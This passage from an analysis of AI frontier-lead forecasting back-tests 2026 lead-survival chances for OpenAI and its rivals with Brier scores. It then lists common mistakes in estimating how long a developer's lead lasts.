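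### Testing the method on 2026

From Claude 3 Opus to 1 January 2026, OpenAI lost the lead three times in 503 days of holding it, and its rivals lost it four times in 169 days. Based on those rates, OpenAI would have a 58% chance of keeping a lead for another 90 days, and a rival would have a 12% chance. Combining the two records gives a 39% chance for any leader.

The test below keeps these chances fixed and makes a new 90-day forecast on the first of each month from January to September. It uses Epoch's September scores for the summer.

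| Forecasts made | Leader | Kept the lead for 90 days | Chance by developer | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | OpenAI | 3 of 3 | 58% | 39% |
| April to June | OpenAI | 0 of 3 | 58% | 39% |
| July to September | Anthropic | 0 of 3 | 12% | 39% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability that a lead would last and the outcome, which is 1 if it lasted and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasts based on separate rates for OpenAI and its rivals scored 0.18, and those based on the pooled rate scored 0.23. A forecaster who knew in advance that a third of the leads would last, and said 33% every time, would have scored 0.22.

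The choice of edition affects the result. If GPT-5.5 Pro had kept its 0.29-point lead over Fable 5 through the summer, the April, May and June forecasts would all have come true. The separate rates would then have scored 0.19 and the pooled rate 0.30, so the separate rates do better either way. The same refit also determines whether a single 180-day forecast from 1 January, with a 34% chance for OpenAI, was right.

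This is weak support, because the nine forecasts overlap and depend on only two lead changes, in June and September. The test also covers only the basic rates, because anyone choosing adjustments for early 2026 now would already know what happened.

It also isn't quite a fair test of the rates, because the scores for 2024 and 2025 come from later editions of the index. In an Epoch AI table from around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, higher than GPT-5.2 has scored in either later edition. A forecaster at the time who had no score for GPT-5.2 Pro could easily have thought Google was in the lead. A proper test would need a copy of the index saved on each forecast date.

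### Common mistakes

- Some forecasts apply the record of AI models to a company. Model spells last 52 days on average, which implies only an 18% chance of surviving 90 days. The sign is a very low estimate for a developer that often replaces its own best model.

- Leaving out an unfinished spell makes leads look too short. Without the one still running on 9 June, OpenAI's mean would have been 161 days instead of 221. The days in the calculation then add up to less than the period it covers.

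- Borrowing calendar time from a slower technology has the opposite effect. A mean of 21 months, taken directly from supercomputer builders, implies an 87% chance of lasting 90 days. An estimate that high should come with evidence that AI progress has slowed or that the leader is far ahead.

- If the lead changes on a day when nobody released a model, the forecaster has probably mixed two editions of an index. Country counts have a similar problem. Epoch has listed Google DeepMind as British in one table and American in another, so the number of national lead changes can differ without any difference in scores.

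- The same evidence can enter a forecast twice. Close rivals, frequent releases and equal computing power all help explain why OpenAI's recent spells were shorter, and those spells are already in its rate. Raising the hazard by a third for each of the three would cut OpenAI's 90-day chance from 56% to 25%. The single increase of a third used here may already count some of that evidence twice.
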